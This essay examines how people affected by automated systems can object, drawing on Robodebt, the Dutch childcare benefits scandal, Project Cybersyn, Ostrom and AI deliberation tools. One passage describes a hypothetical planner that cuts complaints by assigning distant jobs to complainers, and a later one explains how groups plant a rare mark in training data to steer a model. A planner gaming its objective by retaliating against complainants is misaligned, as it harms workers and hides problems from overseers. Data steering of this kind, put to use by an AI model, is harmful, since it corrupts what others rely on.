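Overseers can miss problems that are obvious to the people a system steers. In the heat pump company, a fitter knows after one morning that she can't work with the colleague the planner keeps pairing her with, but the committee that reviews the planner sees only that their crew has an average score.

The planner already collects plenty of data about each fitter, such as how many requests she answers and how long her jobs take. But she doesn't choose to send these data, and they cover only what the company's engineers thought to measure. She does choose to send an objection, and it can raise a point that nobody built into the system, such as that the objective is wrong. The data can't replace objections, because silence is ambiguous. If a depot sends few requests through the app, its fitters may need no help, or they may have given up on the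 app.

### Six ways to object

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation and trying to change it. The table divides these responses further.

| Channel | Who can use it | How fast it works | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anyone who knows where to send it | Days to months | Whatever the recipient chooses to change |
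| Appeal | A person with a decision against her | Weeks to years | That decision, and the rule only if the ruling binds later cases |
| Vote | Members, staff or citizens with a ballot | At fixed intervals | The objective or the rule, for everyone |
| Refusal | Anyone whom the system advises but can't order | At once | Her own part |
| Exit | Anyone who can afford to leave | Hours to months | Her own exposure, or the system if many leave |
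| Collective action | People who can find and trust one another | Slow to organise, then fast | The rule, if enough people take part |

The fastest feedback channels tend to change the least. In McKee and colleagues' network game, a player could refuse a recommendation immediately, but that affected only one link. A vote on the objective changes the system for everyone, but the next vote may be a year away. The people who depend most on a system have the fewest channels. For example, a parent on benefits can't take her claim to another government.

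Appeals are especially slow compared with a learning system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that Australia's administrative tribunal took 38 weeks on average to resolve a case. Welfare appeals were free, but some others cost between A$1,121 and A$3,496. A planner that updates every night goes through 266 versions in that time, so the tribunal would be ruling on a version the company had long since replaced. If nobody had reviewed and stored each version, it might be impossible to find out why the planner made the decision.

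### When complaints lower the score

A company might try to make a planner responsive by deducting points for every complaint. Suppose 30 fitters a month have good reason to complain and half of them do. In some depots, the planner tries separating fitters who work badly together. In others, it happens to give the most distant jobs to fitters who have complained.

| | Fitters with a good reason to complain | Share who complain | Complaints |
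|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| Better crews | 18 | 1 in 2 | 9 |
| Distant jobs for complainers | 30 | 1 in 6 | 5 |

A planner built to reduce complaints keeps assigning distant jobs to workers who complain, because complaints then fall further. Nobody told it to retaliate, and it has no concept of retaliation. A manager with a bonus for few complaints could similarly reduce them by making the form longer. Rewarding a high number of complaints would not help either, since it would encourage trivial ones.

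Like the overseers, the people who run the channel should therefore be independent of the operations department and have no bonus that depends on the count. They need to keep complainants' names from the planner and from the managers who control its settings. They should also ask a random sample of fitters who didn't complain whether they had reason to, because only their answers can fill in the second column of the table. Törnberg makes a similar point about appeals, which can repeat the original decision's biases unless the people who hear them are genuinely independent.

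### Chile's satisfaction meters

Stafford Beer, a British consultant in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms, produced one of the earliest plans for a national feedback channel. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government invited him to Chile to help manage the industries it was taking over, which led to Project Cybersyn. *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from the historian Eden Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), describes how a small team worked on the project with a single mainframe computer until the military coup of September 1973.

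Beer also wanted to hear from citizens at home. The critic Evgeny Morozov, in an account reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, describes a dial that people could turn between extreme unhappiness and complete bliss. Existing television networks would carry the readings, and the government would see how the nation's total happiness changed in response to policy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, says the dials never got beyond a handful of prototypes.

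| Part | Purpose | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Send messages between factories and government | In use, and extended beyond industry during the 1972 strike |
| Forecasting software | Spot unusual changes in production | A temporary version by March 1972; the permanent one required a study of every enterprise |
| Economic simulator | Try out long-term policies | Early versions |
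| Operations room | Let officials see the results and decide | A prototype |
| Workers' models of their own factories | Put workers' knowledge into the system | Beer's recommendation |
| Citizens' meters | Show satisfaction with policy | A handful of prototypes |

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. By Beer's estimate, it carried 2,000 messages a day, from which the government learned where fuel was short and which roads were open. A meter reading lacks the specific content that made it possible to act on these messages. If a million people turned their dials to "unhappy", the government would not know whether the cause was the price of bread or the strike, and nothing would oblige it to respond.

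Beer argued in *Fanfare for Effective Freedom*, a lecture he gave in February 1973, that his work was a way to hand power to the people. He later described the project in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* (1981). The Chilean opposition saw the project as a new form of surveillance. The meters could have served either purpose, depending on whether a reading could be traced to a household. If it could, the junta that overthrew Allende would have inherited a record of which households had been happy under his government.

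### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learning system to decide which childcare benefit applications to investigate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the official inquiries, reports that one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. The authority could demand that they repay everything at once over a missing signature. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some lost their homes.

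The authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, because recovered money counted whether or not the accusation was correct.

Parents did object, but when they asked what was wrong with their applications, they often got no answer. The official handling a case couldn't have explained the risk score either, because the system didn't show which information had produced it. Parents couldn't rebut the suspicion without knowing what it was based on, and they had no way to find out that thousands of others were in the same position.

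In 2017 the National Ombudsman also criticised the treatment of 232 families whom a separate fraud team had pursued, and recommended compensation. The same year, a lawyer inside the tax authority advised her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. The authority followed neither recommendation at the time. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the strict repayment rule until October 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government.

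The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). In its annual report for 2023, the regulator warned that "very little has changed" in government since the inquiry (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

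The model was only part of the problem, since a harsh law and rigid officials would have hurt many families without it. But because the model learns, it can also spread mistakes. If the authority wrongly records an application as incorrect and the parent can't get the record changed, the mistake can become a training example and make the model more likely to flag similar parents. A working appeal would protect those parents as well as the one who brought it.

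### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme applied income averaging, a fixed calculation that involved no learning, to people who had received welfare benefits. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it during 13 fortnights of full-time work. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings for them. The program spreads her annual income over 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in each. Unless she can explain the difference, perhaps with payslips from years ago, she gets a debt notice.

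According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people's deaths were connected to the debts.

Objections came through almost every official channel.

In 2014 lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging income might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

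**Appeals.** The Royal Commission into the robodebt scheme counted 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept a debt based on averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled five times in 2017 that the method was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed the method. Carney's hearings and rulings were private, but an appeal would have moved the case to a level where decisions are public. The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling and said that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

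InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that when a woman brought a test case against robodebt, the department recalculated her debt from her actual income instead of letting the court rule on the method.

**Public criticism.** A minister used information about welfare recipients in the media. The Royal Commission found that this had discouraged criticism and undermined the credibility of complaints. It also found that officials had used deception to get the Ombudsman's report, which the minister then used.

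The tribunal was independent and often right, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The 431 cases involved about one in a thousand of the people affected, so the department could lose all of them and keep almost all the money. Independence protects a feedback channel from the system's operator, but a successful objection changes the system only if it also forces the operator to correct every similar case or defend the rule in public.

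The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded another test case and lawyers filed a class action. The first settlement paid A$112 million. Documents that the Royal Commission later made public led to a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026. The last payments are due in 2028, more than a decade after the first false debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, open their algorithms to independent experts and give people a clear path to review. It also called for a system to publish important first-level tribunal rulings and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Yet in October 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the social services department announced that it would use its own reading of the law to review debts affected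 by a related method, although a recent tribunal decision had cast doubt on that reading.

Amnesty International wants a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights. Such a ban would have covered the Dutch model but not Robodebt, where the fault was in a formula simple enough to check by hand.

### Rights to review and explanation

European law gives individuals two relevant rights, one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and one in the AI Act.

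| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of decision | Based solely on automated processing | Based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and in her view harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What she can demand | Normally, that no such decision is made; where a contract or her consent allows one, a human review and a chance to contest it | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
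| What is missing | Protection when a person takes the final decision | A right to a new decision |

National law can also authorise fully automated decisions under Article 22, provided it includes suitable safeguards.

Article 22 covers any kind of automation, so it could apply to a formula like Robodebt's. But the Dutch authority could have argued that its officials, not the model, decided what happened to parents. The European Court of Justice weakened that argument in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 would cover a model like the Dutch one even if an official took the final decision, because the AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. It would probably not cover Robodebt, since a fixed formula written by people is not an AI system under the act.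 It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027.

Neither right suits a system that steers through many small changes. If a planner gives a fitter slightly worse crews every day for a year, no single assignment may affect her significantly. Any explanation she gets concerns only her own case. She can't use either article to demand a different objective or to find out how the planner treats everyone else.

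### Users who change their own rules

Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had managed shared resources without a central planner, in some cases for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese forests and Spanish irrigation systems with arrangements that failed. She found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
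- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and increase
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
- a right to organise without interference from the authorities
- for large resources, smaller organisations nested within larger ones

The fishers of Alanya in Turkey show how users of a shared resource can find a good rule. In the 1970s they were fighting over the best spots. After more than ten years of trial and error, they drew lots for numbered spots each September and moved one spot along each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The rule took almost no effort to enforce, because anyone who took the best spot out of turn would meet its rightful holder there. In this human-driven feedback loop, the people who suffer from a bad trial also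 decide whether to repeat it.

Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies, so groups that already got on well may have been better at making rules. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested part of the idea in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Players in a prisoner's dilemma voted on whether to introduce a fine for exploiting a cooperator, and a computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or impose an outcome. The fine increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it, even after the researchers accounted for who had voted for it.

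A central planner still has advantages. It can compare hundreds of groups, and it can help strangers who will never meet again, as in the flower game. Alanya's fishers needed a decade to develop one rule. Ostrom's groups had at most about 15,000 members and often excluded outsiders, who might have had a good claim to the resource. A planner that only proposes rules would leave the choice to the users, but one that keeps adjusting the rule by itself takes away their say in changing it, which is the third feature on Ostrom's list.

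### AI that helps people deliberate

Changing rules together requires discussion, which becomes difficult in large groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups in several steps:

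1. Each person writes down her opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the likely winner.
4. People criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts a revision.
5. They choose between the final versions.

Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the successful statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

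The participants never talked to one another, and nobody had to act on their statements. If a company used the system to consult its staff, whoever ran it could choose the question. A draft that pleased most people could also leave out a serious objection from one depot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) addresses the loss of minority views by producing a small set of statements that together represent the population, instead of a single statement that everybody must accept.

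*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to write criticisms on behalf of people who are absent. This would let thousands of people "take part" easily. But a model's guess at a fitter's objections is data about her. She hasn't chosen to raise those objections, and the guess can't include a grievance that started this morning.

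### Teaching the system from below

People who have no formal channel can sometimes influence a learning system through the data it learns from. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) analyse this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Suppose freelancers want a platform's software to classify them as suited to a certain job. They all put the same unusual mark in their CVs and list that job in the data the platform trains on. If the software learns the pattern perfectly, the share of marked CVs that it classifies as they want is at least:

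1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

Here α is the group's share of all users, and ξ is the share of other people's CVs that contain the mark by chance. If 1 percent of users take part and the mark appears in one in 10,000 other CVs, the group succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. If the mark appears in one in 100, the guaranteed success rate falls to 1 percent. A tiny group can therefore succeed if its mark is rare enough, a pattern Hardt and colleagues confirmed by training a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of real CVs.

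The platform can filter out the mark once it is noticed, and people with harmful aims can use the same method. The method also works only on systems that learn. Robodebt used a formula that did not learn, so the people who received its notices could not have changed it this way.

Acting together can also be a social dilemma. In the #DeclineNow campaign, couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash refused badly paid orders because the platform then offered those orders to other couriers for slightly more. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign and finds that couriers as a group always gain. But when there are many more couriers than orders, those who decline lose work, while those who accept everything collect the higher pay. The model suggests that couriers could solve this by organising themselves into shifts, so that fewer compete for orders at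 once.
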